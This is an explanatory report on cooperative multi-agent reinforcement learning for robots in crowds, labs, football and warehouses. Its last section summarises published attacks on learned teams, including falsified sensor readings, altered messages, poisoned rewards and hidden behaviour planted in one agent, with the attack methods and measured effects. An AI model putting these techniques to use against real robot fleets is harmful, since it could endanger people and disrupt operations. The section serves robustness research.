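The only CoopUQ collision happened in a corridor with three people. It may not have involved a person, because the researchers say robots hemmed in by pedestrians can hit a wall.

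The difference between 15 collisions and one is unlikely to be due to chance. The lower collision rate is much less certain, since one collision in 48 independent runs is compatible with a true rate from nearly zero to about 11%. Even at one in 48, a fleet making 200 such trips a day would have about four collisions a day.

Wang, Yao and colleagues also ran a version of SAMARL in their own simulator, which has walls and obstacles. That version succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 93% for SAMARL in the open space where it was originally tested, so success rates from different papers aren't comparable.

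### Other ways to get a robot through a crowd

Much recent work on social robots uses a single robot and learning methods other than cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. *SocialNav* (2025) describes a large model, trained partly by imitating recorded human movement, that steered a four-legged robot from a cloud server. The robot succeeded in 85% of its real-world trials, including 18 of 20 at a street crossing. *Ratatouille* (2025) describes an imitation-trained robot in a public food court at lunchtime. It moved smoothly with the crowd most of the time but occasionally hit people, and once clipped someone while trying to turn around them.

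Several robots can also share a space with people without learned coordination. *Socially Consistent Multi-Robot Navigation Using Decoupled Planning and Trajectory Coordination* (2026) plans the robots' routes and then coordinates them. It avoids reinforcement learning because a black-box policy's behavior is hard to predict or guarantee. That argument would probably persuade a hospital, especially one whose robots mostly travel between known points. None of the tests described here documents a hospital, delivery or care fleet that runs on cooperative MARL.

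### A teammate nobody can retrain

If two robots have learned clashing conventions, an engineer can retrain them both. A person in the corridor is also part of the coordination problem, but has their own habits, which the engineer can't retrain.

Suppose a robot has trained only with copies of itself, and they have all learned to keep left, so they always pass each other. If the robot then meets a person who keeps right nine times out of ten, the two end up on the same side of the corridor in 90% of encounters. A robot that chose its side at random would do so in only 50%. Training maximised $J(\pi, \pi)$, the policy's score when paired with itself, but the robot now needs to do well with people. Its score with a human $h$, $J(\pi, h)$, can be terrible even when $J(\pi, \pi)$ is perfect.

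In the MIT work, Chen and colleagues tested this in simulation. They trained one version of their policy without the penalty for being on the wrong side and ran it on 200 random cases. With two agents, they passed each other on the right 90% of the time, like most pedestrians in North America. But they also overtook on the right 63% of the time, which those pedestrians would not expect. This mixture caused the agents no trouble because they all shared it. With the penalty, passing on the right rose to 98%, and 83% of overtaking followed the human convention. The average delay per trip rose only from 0.27 to 0.31 seconds.

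The partners in that test were still copies of the policy. *Mapless Navigation among Dynamics with Social-safety-awareness* (2019) tested MIT's earlier policy in ten simulated crowds of at least eight pedestrians who ignored it. The policy relied on others giving way, so it kept stopping to wait and easily became trapped. Neither experiment used human partners, so it is unclear how large the problem is with real people. The success in the campus building suggests that people can be accommodating, and they may have done much of the avoiding.

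Many simulators now make the robot invisible to the simulated people. Wang, Mao and colleagues justify this by noting that an elderly person, or someone on the phone, may not notice a robot in time. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) adds that a robot can't learn to force its way through people who never step aside. Both are good reasons, but the policy gets no practice with people who do respond, for instance by stopping to let the robot pass just as it stops for them.

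More realistic stand-ins for pedestrians might help. *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) simulates pedestrians with 24 moving joints, controlled by networks trained on recorded human motion. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) places a simulated robot among real people recorded in walking videos. But when its simulator replayed the path of the person who filmed each video, it registered a collision in 28% of episodes. Either people pass each other more closely than the simulator allows or the reconstructed positions are imprecise, and in both cases the simulated collisions differ from what happened in the street.

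In *TRACER* (2026), robots instead predict how people will respond to their movements and replan accordingly. In 320 simulated episodes with three robots and two people, the share with a collision fell from 53.8% when the robots acted independently to 30.3% with this method.

### Attacks on algorithms modelled on social skills

People cooperate partly by working out what others know, sensing roughly what a crowd is doing and judging whether others will do their share. In the preliminary working paper *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021) argue that algorithms built on these skills give an attacker new targets. They describe three attacks and test one.

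Some algorithms keep a **public belief**, a running estimate of each player's private information based on what everyone has observed. An attacker can falsify that estimate even if the observations are correct. The test used a two-player trading game in which each player receives one of 12 items, sends one of 12 signals, and then privately requests a trade. Both score 1 if their requests match and 0 otherwise, so each must learn what the other's signal means. If both guessed the other's item, they would succeed in one of every 144 games on average.

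The attack was white-box and took place during training. It shifted each number $x$ in the belief by a fixed amount in the direction that most increased the training error $L$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right)$$

Undisturbed players had almost always found the best strategy after 1,000 training episodes. Players under attack did so significantly less often, even at the smallest setting, $\epsilon = 0.3$. That setting is still large on a scale from 0 to 1, where each of the 12 items has a probability of about 0.08 before any signals. Large errors in a shared belief can therefore stop a pair from learning to cooperate, which is less surprising than if a subtle attack had done so.

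In a very large group, an agent may track only the average observation of the others. If an attacker shifts the readings of $n$ agents out of $N$ by $\delta$, the average moves by $n\delta/N$. Shifting every robot's position reading by 10 cm might escape notice but would move the average by 10 cm. Averaging does protect the group against a single false reading, since one robot in a group of 100 would have to misreport its position by 10 m to have the same effect.

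In a **social dilemma**, each agent can gain by letting the others down. For example, all robots benefit from a clear corridor, but each gains by going first. The proposed attacker disturbs an agent's policy network so that the agent stops cooperating. This matters less for cooperative MARL, because agents that share one reward gain nothing by defecting. It could matter for delivery robots from rival companies on the same pavement.

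The trading game has no sensors, no moving bodies and no people, and neither SAMARL nor CoopUQ uses any of these three techniques. Still, a robot's picture of its teammates may also be open to attack. CoopUQ gives neighbours' data more influence where it disagrees with the robot's own. This lets a robot learn about a person behind a corner, but it could also give forged data the most influence where the robot can't check it. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that delayed messages and random position errors reduced prediction accuracy only modestly, but they did not test deliberate forgery.

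### Who gets hurt

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists physical harm and loss of human trust among the results of unsafe behaviour around people. The people most at risk are those who can't easily step aside. A 50 kg robot at walking pace has about 36 joules of kinetic energy, less than the 53 joules of a small racing drone at top speed, but it has about 12 times the drone's momentum, which matters more for knocking someone over. For a frail person, the fall could be much worse than the impact. The rewards in CoopUQ and SAMARL don't reflect this difference in risk. CoopUQ deducts 20 points whoever the robot hits, and SAMARL deducts the same for hitting a person as for hitting another robot.

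Robots that are too cautious cause a different problem, which is delay. In both CoopUQ timeouts, the robots failed to arrive in time, and the researchers mainly blame such timeouts on robots slowing down or moving back and forth near people and obstacles. Delays like this are a nuisance in a lobby but more serious in a hospital corridor, where two robots waiting for each other could hold up a patient being taken to surgery. Anyone could probably also stop a cautious robot on purpose by repeatedly stepping in front of it, without touching its software.

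None of these tests involved handing anything over. If a robot lets go before the person has a firm grip, the harm depends on whether it was carrying towels or a glass bottle. Reporting errors between robots can also cause harm. If two robots share a medicine round and one wrongly reports a delivery as complete, a patient may miss a dose, and if a correct report gets lost, the patient may receive two.

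The harm from lost trust is harder to measure. After one bad collision, staff might reasonably stop using the whole fleet, since all the robots run the same policy. They would then have to do the carrying themselves, on a schedule planned around the robots' help.

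## Do walking robots, robot arms and warehouse fleets use it, and what would a failure of coordination cost?

Small teams of walking robots have used cooperative MARL in demonstrations, but there is little evidence that factories or warehouses rely on it. Pairs of four-legged robots have pushed boxes and passed a football using policies trained with MAPPO. The much larger fleets in Amazon's warehouses get their tasks from a central coordinator.

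Papers often call this area "embodied intelligence", meaning learning by agents that act through a physical body. On the ground and the factory floor, the term mostly covers walking robots, robot arms and warehouse vehicles, although drones and delivery robots have bodies too. Li and colleagues describe how a robot that misidentifies an object may reason from that mistake, make an unsafe plan and carry it out. In a team, the robot's movement also affects what the other robots do next.

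### Two robots pushing a box

Feng, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-Agent Loco-Manipulation for Long-Horizon Quadrupedal Pushing*, used two Unitree Go1 robots, which are four-legged and about the size of a dog. Together they pushed a 6.8 kg box around obstacles and a 3.3 kg T-shaped block to a target. The control system had three levels:

- **Route:** A conventional search program plotted a route once, at the start. A central policy with data on both robots, the object and the map then chose the next point to push towards, 50 times a second.
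- **Pushing:** Each robot ran a copy of a policy trained with MAPPO, which chose that robot's speed and direction.
- **Walking:** The manufacturer's own software moved the legs.

Only the pushing level was cooperative MARL. Both robots followed the same central policy, and 24 motion-capture cameras tracked the robots and the object.

One term in the pushing reward guided each robot to a useful place to push:

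$$r_i = \mathbf{n}_i \cdot \mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{n}_i$ and $\mathbf{g}$ are arrows of length 1, where $\mathbf{n}_i$ points straight into the object from the part of its surface nearest robot $i$, and $\mathbf{g}$ points from the object towards the next point. A robot directly behind the object scores 1, a robot at its side scores 0, and a robot in front of it scores −1. In a simulated test with short pushes and a 20-second limit, the team succeeded 57% of the time with this term and 13% without it.

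In longer simulated runs, the full system brought the object within a metre of a target more than 10 metres away in 77.5% of runs with a box, 63.5% with a T-shaped block and 71.2% with a heavy cylinder. A single robot succeeded in 4.5%, 21.2% and 0% of runs. On average, the full system succeeded in about 71% of runs and the best alternative in 35%, so the reported 36% improvement is in percentage points. Three robots pushed the cylinder better than two, but a fourth made the results slightly worse because the robots got in each other's way.

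Feng and colleagues also observed a coordination failure in one alternative design, where the high-level policy gave each robot its own destination. The robots usually reached their destinations, but sometimes one of them disrupted the object's movement towards the target. This design succeeded with the box in only 0.23% of runs.

The physical robots completed both tasks, but the paper gives no number of trials or success rate for them.

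### Football on four legs and on two

Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, had three Go1 robots play two against one on a 10 by 8 metre court. The researchers first trained walking, dribbling and kicking as separate skills, then used MAPPO to train a policy that chose a skill and one of eight directions five times a second.

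The reward was 1,000 points for a goal, −1,000 for conceding one and −500 for sending the ball out, plus smaller terms such as one for moving the ball forward. It included no points for passing, but the robots learned to pass because it helped them score. In simulation, one attacker learned to wait until the defender came close and then pass to its teammate. In another game, an attacker blocked the defender's path so that its teammate could get behind the defender.

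The real robots located the ball with onboard laser scanners and broadcast their positions to each other by radio. Fixed rules still limited the learned policy. For example, one rule allowed a robot to kick only when it was near the ball, and another prevented it from walking into other robots.

The physical tests were more limited than the paper's title suggests. When two learned attackers played together, the defender followed a hand-written rule to always walk towards the ball. When the defender used a learned policy, a person replaced one of the attackers. The win rates come from simulation, where the attackers beat the ball-chasing defender in 89.2% of 1,000 games. When they started outside the area used in training, they won only 68.9%, which nearly tripled the share of games they failed to win.

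The most successful team in the 2026 humanoid competitions used much less learning. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's Booster K1 robots won every football event they entered that year and played in the first match between two teams of eleven humanoids. The robots learned to walk, kick and stand up through reinforcement learning, but people designed their tactics, positioning and passing.

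Each robot calculates position assignments for the whole team and then takes its own assigned position. The calculation minimises the longest distance any player has to walk, then the second longest, and so on. With ten outfield players, there are 3,628,800 possible assignments. Checking them all took about 150 milliseconds, too slow for robots that make decisions 60 times a second, so the developers switched to a method that takes less than one millisecond.

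The robots will agree only if they start from the same data, so each one uses the position it last sent to its teammates, even when it has a newer estimate. The two drones choosing between two sites could avoid a clash in the same way. A lost message can still make two robots calculate different assignments. For the important decision of who goes to the ball, the designers preferred sending two robots to sending none.

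Hasselbring and colleagues attribute B-Human's victories partly to their robots' fast walking and accurate kicking, which would have helped with any tactics. The victories therefore don't show that scripted teamwork is better than learned teamwork.

### Eight arms and one policy

A factory cell can contain several robot arms that must share tasks without hitting each other. Engineers usually plan these movements by hand. *RoboBallet* (Lai, Go and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often takes hundreds or thousands of hours, and presents a system that learns to plan the movements in simulation and then plans for a new arrangement in seconds.

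RoboBallet trains one central policy, so it is not cooperative MARL. Every tenth of a second, the policy sets the speed of every joint on every arm, or 56 joints for eight arms. It represents the cell as a graph whose nodes are arms, tasks and obstacles. The network learns once how an arm should respond to another arm or to an obstacle, then applies the same rule to every such pair.

In simulation, the largest test had eight arms, 30 obstacles and 40 tasks, each requiring an arm to reach a given position and angle. The tolerance was 2.5 cm and 15 degrees, so a real job would need a further step for precise contact. In a smaller set of tests with 20 tasks, doubling the arms from four to eight cut the average time from about 7.5 to 4.5 seconds, a 40% reduction rather than the 60% reported in the paper.

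If a command would make an arm collide, the simulator stops that arm for the current step. This keeps the plan free of collisions in the simulator, but a stopped arm may still block another.

The researchers trained the policy to leave a 1 cm safety gap and smoothed its plans, which four real Franka arms then carried out. Engineers can inspect such a plan before the arms move, which they can't do with a team that decides as it goes along. But the plan depends on timing, and an arm moving at one metre per second uses up the 1 cm gap if it runs 10 milliseconds late.

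| System | Physical robots | What they learned | What people designed | Training | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 2 four-legged | Pushing and choice of next point | Route search | MAPPO for pushing, one central policy above it | Both tasks completed, no success rate |
| Su and colleagues | 3 four-legged | Skills and team tactics | Limits on kicking and walking | MAPPO for tactics | Passes and goals shown, no win rate |
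| Hasselbring and colleagues | Up to 11 humanoids per team | Walking, kicking, standing up | Tactics, positions, passing | Individual skills | Won every event entered in 2026 |
| Lai and colleagues | 4 arms | Task sharing and movement | Smoothing and collision stop | One central policy | Plans ran on the real arms |

The pushing and arm demonstrations used physical robots in laboratories. The four-legged robots played some of their football outdoors, but on a court the researchers had mapped in advance, so this is at most a borderline field trial.

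### What do warehouses run?

Warehouses seem well suited to cooperative MARL because hundreds of similar robots share one floor, but the published experiments are much smaller. In RWARE, a common simulated warehouse, robots move around a grid. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) used two or four robots on RWARE grids of 10 by 11 and 10 by 20 squares. In *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025), standard settings failed because the robots received rewards too rarely. After adjustments, the best team learned to deliver packages, but the researchers transferred it only to another simulator.

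*JaxRobotarium* (2025) tested a warehouse task on four small physical robots in a testbed. As a team, the robots earned one point for each package loaded and three for each delivered, with no penalty for collisions. A safety guard called a barrier function kept them apart. Small testbeds are also useful for security research, and one attack experiment used ten wheeled robots.

Newer research tries to handle unreliable radio links. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos, 2026) organizes robots into centrally coordinated groups. When messages fail to arrive, each group estimates the missing information, and a safety filter changes commands that would break a safety limit. The method improved task completion in simulation.

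Amazon has hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots, and its researchers have published on both fleet-wide models and cooperative MARL. *DeepFleet* (2025), from Amazon Robotics, presents "multi-agent foundation models" to support fleet coordination. The models were trained to predict what robots will do, and a central coordinator still assigns the tasks. The researchers say they hope eventually to use the models beyond simulation.

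The most accurate model had trained on about five million robot-hours of data. When it predicted the next 60 seconds on unfamiliar floors, its estimate of the time robots lose to congestion was off by 3.4%. Its predicted paths were off by an average of 8.7 metres, even after the researchers corrected for timing differences. Such a model might be useful for forecasting congestion, but its path errors are far too large for steering a robot past its neighbour.

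Amazon's other project is cooperative MARL, but its agents aren't robots. In a sorting warehouse, robots drop packages into chutes, and each chute serves one destination at a time. If a destination has too few chutes, its packages go round again. Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, make each destination an agent that can request up to ten more chutes at each step. Its reward is

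$$r_i = -c_i - 2a_i$$

where $c_i$ is the number of its packages going round again and $a_i$ is the number of chutes it adds. If three new chutes would leave 40 packages circulating, the reward is −46. If five would leave only 10, it is −20, so the extra chutes are worthwhile.

The agents compete for a limited number of chutes, so a central solver adds up their predicted rewards and picks the combination with the highest total. In simulation, the method reduced recirculating packages by an average of 80%. According to Liu and colleagues, Amazon's sorting warehouses often use simpler rules that react to the current situation.

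### Does a humanoid "swarm" learn as a team?

Claims about swarms of humanoids need the same test as claims about military drone swarms. A shared task list, or the same model in every robot, would not pass it. B-Human's robots follow rules that people wrote when they vote on tactics and negotiate positions over Wi-Fi, although this looks like collective intelligence.

Research on learned humanoid teams is at an earlier stage. In *TeamHOI* (2026), several simulated humanoids learn to carry a table. They are not assigned places, so they must choose where to hold it from 64 points around the edge. If they all gather at one end, the other end has no support.

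*Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025) used a real humanoid, but paired it with a person. The robot senses only its own body and infers from this how the load is moving. The method reduced the person's effort by 31% in simulation, and 23 people tried carrying objects with the real robot. The study is good evidence that a robot can learn to share a load, but it didn't train two robots as a team or show that humanoids carry loads together in factories.

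### When one robot misjudges its partner

Suppose robots A and B carry a uniform 20 kg crate, one metre long, by its ends. The crate weighs about 196 newtons, so each robot should support about 98 newtons.

1. B wrongly estimates that A is lifting 128 newtons. To keep the total at 196, B reduces its own force to 68. This would be the right response if the estimate were correct.
2. A is still lifting 98, so the total is 30 newtons too low, and the whole shortfall is at B's end. That end starts to fall with an acceleration of 6 metres per second squared, while A's end rises at half that rate.
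3. After 0.2 seconds, B's end has dropped 12 cm and A's has risen 6 cm. The crate is tilted by about 10 degrees, and loose contents may slide towards B.
4. B notices the drop and tries to stop its end of the crate within 5 cm. If A keeps lifting 98 newtons, B now needs about 170. If its arm can handle only 150, a joint is overloaded or B drops the crate.

A can respond reasonably and still make the problem worse. Because its end of the crate is rising, A may reduce its force as if it were lifting too hard, which leaves the crate with even less support.

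Some errors cause no visible movement. If each robot pushes inwards on the crate with an extra 50 newtons, the forces cancel and the crate stays still. Cameras would show nothing wrong while the extra force strained the robots' joints and squeezed the crate. A team that carries loads therefore needs force sensors as well as position data.

### When everyone waits

Warehouse robots can deadlock without colliding. Suppose four robots meet at a crossing, and each needs to enter the square that the next one occupies. Each correctly waits to avoid a collision, so none of them can ever move. Sun and colleagues note in their survey of multi-agent coordination that if A depends on B and B depends on C, resolving the conflict between A and B must also involve C. A solution that considers only neighbouring pairs can therefore fail.

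Central planners often prevent such conflicts by routing the robots one at a time. The planner routes the first robot as if it were alone, then routes the second to avoid the first, and so on. A bad order can trap the later robots. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained one central policy to choose the order. The researchers, from MIT and the warehouse company Symbotic, tested it in simulated warehouses modelled on those of Amazon and Symbotic.

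They report tasks completed per robot in 800 steps. Multiplying by the number of robots gives the output of the whole warehouse:

| Simulated warehouse | Order of robots | 80 robots | 100 robots | 120 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-style | Random | 2,302 tasks | 2,249 tasks | 1,961 tasks |
| Amazon-style | Learned | 2,444 tasks | 2,559 tasks | 2,723 tasks |
| Symbotic-style | Random | 1,269 tasks | 1,085 tasks | 716 tasks |

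With a random order in the Symbotic-style warehouse, adding 40 robots reduced total output by 44% without any robot breaking down. In the more open Amazon-style warehouse, the learned order made the extra robots increase output instead of reducing it. The learned order also helped in the Symbotic-style warehouse, but output there still fell from 1,418 to 1,329 tasks when the fleet grew from 80 to 100 robots.

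Zheng and colleagues' system keeps a conventional planner and uses learning for one decision within it. They didn't compare it with fully learned teams, because earlier teams of that kind had not consistently beaten conventional planners.

### What failure would cost

In the pushing and football demonstrations, a coordination failure would probably result in a fallen robot, a damaged object or a lost match. It would matter more at a construction site or in a search and rescue operation, which Feng and colleagues suggest as future uses, because the robots might push a heavy object into a person or block an escape route. Both studies used the Go1, a commercial robot, so flaws in the manufacturer's software could affect the robots whatever policy they ran.

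In a factory cell, a collision can damage two arms and the product between them, and lost production may cost more than the repairs. Lai and colleagues note that factories that can't tolerate a stoppage need a backup plan for the loss of each arm. An eight-arm cell needs eight plans, and 28 more to cover the loss of any two arms. People make these plans by hand, so preparing for failure is expensive too. A fast planner such as RoboBallet could produce them in advance or when an arm fails. However, one program would then control every arm, so an attacker who changed its plan could cause collisions throughout the cell.

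A warehouse deadlock mainly causes delays. If a floor normally sorts 10,000 packages an hour and loses 44% of its output, as in the worst simulated case, 4,400 fewer packages are sorted each hour. Staff can clear the blockage and restart the robots, but packages that have missed their lorry will still arrive late. People who enter the floor to clear it could be hurt if the robots restart too soon.

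Shared loads are the most dangerous of these uses when a person is holding the other end. In the crate example, a person in B's place would go from holding back the equivalent of 10 kg to about 17 kg within a fraction of a second. They could strain their back or drop the crate on their feet. Limiting the force the robot's joints can apply won't protect the person if the robot suddenly lifts too little.

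## How can false observations, messages or training data mislead a team?

Researchers have made teams that won almost every simulated battle lose every one by falsifying what a single agent senses. Others have done similar damage by corrupting the rewards during training or by planting hidden behaviour in one agent. The attacks described here ran in games and grid worlds, so they show how learned teams fail when someone can access their data, but not how easily anyone could access a physical team's data.

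### What the attacker changes, and what they must know

An attacker can falsify what an agent senses, alter what agents tell one another, or interfere with training. (Taking over a team member and choosing its actions is a different kind of attack.) The knowledge required varies widely:

| What the attacker changes | When | What the attacker must know or have |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | During operation | From the full network down to only the number and range of the readings |
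| Messages | During operation | The full network, in the most detailed recent test |
| Rewards | During training | Nothing about the network |
| One agent's training | Before deployment | A copy of the trained team and a simulator |

A white-box attacker has the network's parameters, so they can calculate how a small change to any input would affect each possible action. Black-box attackers don't have the parameters, but they differ widely in what else they can see. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most black-box attackers still need to record what the agents observe and how they respond. With those records, an attacker can train a substitute network, calculate an attack on it, and hope that the attack also works on the original. There is much less research on attackers who see only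 the observations, or nothing at all.

### The attacker's objective

The attacker wants to minimise the sum of rewards that the team has trained to maximise, without changing the data enough for anyone to notice. For an attack on observations, the problem is

$$\min_{\delta_0,\delta_1,\dots}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,\mathbf{a}_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

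where the agents choose their actions $\mathbf{a}_t$ after receiving $o_t+\delta_t$ instead of the true observations $o_t$. The condition means that no single reading may change by more than $\epsilon$.

A small $\epsilon$ can be enough to change a decision when the options are close. In the simulated battles of SMAC, agents often win by all shooting at the weakest enemy. Suppose enemy A has a health of 0.50, enemy B has 0.54, and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. The attacker can make one agent read 0.45 for A and 0.59 for B, and another read 0.55 for A and 0.49 for B. The first agent then shoots at A and the second at B, although no reading is off by more than 0.05. The damage comes from the mismatch between the agents' choices, as in the example of two drones and two sites.

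Researchers measure the size of a change in different ways, so their limits aren't directly comparable. Some limit the change to each reading, some limit the sum of the changes to all the readings, and others limit the straight-line distance between the true and false data. A total change of 8.3 across 96 readings could mean a shift of about 0.09 in each, or a shift of about 1.7 in five of them, which is nearly the whole range on a scale from −1 to 1.

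### Deceiving one agent in five

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published what they describe as the first study of attacks on cooperative teams. The work is now mainly of historical interest, but later attacks still use its two steps:

1. **Find the action that hurts the team most.** The attacker leaves the other agents' policies unchanged and trains a new policy for the victim, with the aim of minimising the team's reward. Because the teammates no longer change, this is an ordinary single-agent learning problem.
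2. **Find a small change to the victim's observation that produces that action.** The attacker calculates which pair of readings would most favour the harmful action over the alternatives and shifts those two. The process repeats until the victim's network chooses the harmful action or the attacker reaches a limit.

The first step requires only black-box access, because the attacker can learn by querying the victim's policy and its environment. The second step was white-box and used the victim's parameters and observations, though Lin and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a replica of the network instead.

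The attack was tested on a SMAC battle with five units on each side. The team had trained with QMIX, an algorithm that combines the agents' estimates of the value of their own actions into one estimate for the whole team. The attacker deceived one of the five agents.

| What the victim does | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its policy undisturbed | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Acts at random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
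| Takes the action its own network rates worst | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Takes the actions the attacker learned | 9.35 | 0% |
| Receives false observations that induce those actions | 9.38 | 0% |

This confirms the widely quoted fall in win rate to 0%. The starting win rate is 98.9% in the paper's abstract and 99.8% in its results table, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion.

The second row of the table matters more because it shows that the team lost more than 96% of its games even when one agent acted at random. The two sides had the same units, so losing one useful fighter out of five was nearly enough to decide the battle, and choosing the bad agent's actions cleverly added little. In a task where the team could more easily make up for losing one agent, a deceived teammate might do much more damage than a useless one, or a single bad agent might hardly matter.

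The false observations worked almost as well as direct control of the agent. The victim typically hid until its team was nearly beaten, then walked towards the enemy. But the attack needed to make large enough changes to the data. In a version that moved the readings only in small fixed steps, the team still won 81% of its games when the attack aimed for the learned actions.

A cruder attack can also work if it reaches more agents. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) made a single white-box adjustment to the agents' observations at each step, with $\epsilon$ at 0.05. On the same five-unit map, a QMIX team's win rate dropped from 96.9% to 9.4%, and a MAPPO team's from 100% to 65.6%. With 11 units, both teams started at 100%, and QMIX fell to 0% and MAPPO to 31.3%. Each figure comes from only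 32 games, but the difference between the algorithms is large. The researchers suspect that the central part of the training explains this difference, since the agents' own networks had the same structure.

Most of the learned teams that have run on real roads or laboratory floors were trained with MAPPO, so results for QMIX may overstate how easily those teams would fail. Even so, a policy that loses a third of its games under attack is not secure.

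### Attacking without the network

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AdapAM, an attack that first trains imitation agents on records of what the real agents observed and did. Another network learns to distinguish the real agents' actions from the imitation agents' actions, and the imitation agents improve until it no longer can. The attacker then has substitute networks whose parameters they know.

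AdapAM also trains a policy that picks a victim and a harmful action at every step. In a battle, the agent whose mistake would do the most damage changes from moment to moment, so always deceiving the same agent wastes much of the attacker's effort. Finally, AdapAM finds a small change to the observation that would make its imitation of the victim choose the harmful action, and applies that change to what the real victim observes.

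Attacking one victim at a time, AdapAM cut the win rate from 100% to 0% in a SMAC battle with eight agents, and from 94% to 28% in one with 27 agents against 30 enemies. In the same tests, the attack by Lin and colleagues left win rates of 32% and 47%, even though it uses the real network's parameters. Choosing the victim well apparently more than made up for having to use an imitation of the network. However, AdapAM's designers chose the tasks and ran the older attack themselves.

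Chen and colleagues call their setting "strict black-box", but the attacker needs more access than that suggests. The policy that picks the victims takes the state of the whole environment as input and learns from the team's rewards. The attacker can also control a victim's actions while preparing the attack, which the researchers compare to a driver taking over from a self-driving car. Somebody could do all this in private with a simulator and a copy of the team, but not by watching a working fleet from outside.

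Andam and colleagues removed most of these advantages. Their attacker knows how many agents there are, how many readings each receives and the range of those readings. It has no access to the agents' actions, rewards, networks or training environment. The researchers tested one version in which the attacker can read the observations before changing them, and another in which it can only add something to them without reading them.

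**If the attacker can read the observations**, the Misalign attack exploits the fact that teammates' observations are related. If one robot detects an object to its left, the robot facing it probably detects the same object to its right. The attacker trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from everybody else's, written $o_{-i}$. Then the attacker looks for the change that makes the prediction as wrong as possible:

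$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|f(o_{-i}+\delta_{-i})-(o_i+\delta_i)\big\|^2$$

A large error means the agents' observations are no longer consistent with each other. The attacker assumes that agents with conflicting information will coordinate badly, and never works out which action would be harmful.

**If the attacker can't read the observations**, the Hadamard attack adds a fixed pattern to each agent's data. With four agents and four readings each, the pattern could be:

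| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $+\epsilon$ | $+\epsilon$ | $+\epsilon$ | $+\epsilon$ |
| Agent B | $+\epsilon$ | $-\epsilon$ | $+\epsilon$ | $-\epsilon$ |
| Agent C | $+\epsilon$ | $+\epsilon$ | $-\epsilon$ | $-\epsilon$ |
| Agent D | $+\epsilon$ | $-\epsilon$ | $-\epsilon$ | $+\epsilon$ |

Any two rows match in two places and differ in two, so as vectors they are at right angles. Pushing two agents in opposite directions would separate them further, but three or more directions can't all be opposite to one another.

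Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks: ten in which agents gather food on a grid, six in the simulated warehouse RWARE, and six StarCraft battles. The Misalign attacker normally recorded 5,000 steps of observations, though 1,000 were often enough, while the QMIX teams trained for up to 20 million steps in StarCraft. The researchers also tested two stronger attackers, one that had the real network and one that imitated it from 5,000 steps of observations and actions.

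- **StarCraft:** Misalign beat the imitation attack at many values of $\epsilon$ in five of the six battles, and came close to the white-box attack in two. The Hadamard attack was barely better than random noise in three.
- **Warehouse:** Both attacks came close to the imitation attack in nearly every task. Hadamard was slightly better than Misalign when the robots' view was shortest, because their observations then had less in common.
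- **Food gathering:** At least one of the two attacks matched or beat the imitation attack in six of the ten tasks.

As with the grid agents, keeping a policy secret therefore gives limited protection. But the imitation attacker might have done better with more than 5,000 steps, so the results don't show that information about the agents' actions is useless.

These attackers also need considerable access, even if they know very little. In most of the tests, they could alter every agent's observations. Misalign remained strong when it targeted at least half of the team, which in a swarm of 16 drones would mean tampering with the sensor data of at least eight at once.

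Many of the attacked teams still finished the job but took longer. In one of the food-gathering tasks, an attack with $\epsilon = 0.2$ made episodes 52% longer, and in a version where all the agents had to act together to collect each item, it made them 104% longer. The largest increase in any task was 286%, at $\epsilon = 0.75$. In a few cases the attack shortened episodes, by up to 10%. Andam and colleagues argue that delay is a more realistic goal for a limited attacker than total failure, and that researchers often overlook it. A warehouse that takes twice as long to fill its orders could lose a lot of money before anyone suspected an attack.

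### Why a false message travels further

A false sensor reading enters one agent's policy and affects the other agents only if that agent acts on it or passes it on. A false broadcast reaches every recipient at the same step, so one altered message in a team of 20 can mislead 19 agents before any of them has moved.

Some teams exchange several rounds of messages before each action, so a recipient may mix the false information into its next message and pass it to agents that were out of range of the original one. Recipients often can't check the content, because a message is most useful when it reports something they can't sense themselves.

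A false report that reaches one agent can do more damage than one that reaches the whole team. A vehicle at a junction may drive into another if it alone receives a false report that the road is clear. If every vehicle instead receives a false report that the road is blocked, they may all stop, which causes a delay. An attacker who can alter the messages to one chosen recipient can deliberately make its information differ from that of the other vehicles.

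Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, tested this narrower kind of attack. Their white-box attacker alters some of the messages that one agent receives and leaves everybody else's alone. To choose which messages to alter, the attacker calculates how sensitive the victim's decision is to each one. If $m_{jk}$ is the $k$-th number in the message from agent $j$, and $L$ measures progress towards the attacker's goal, the score for that message is

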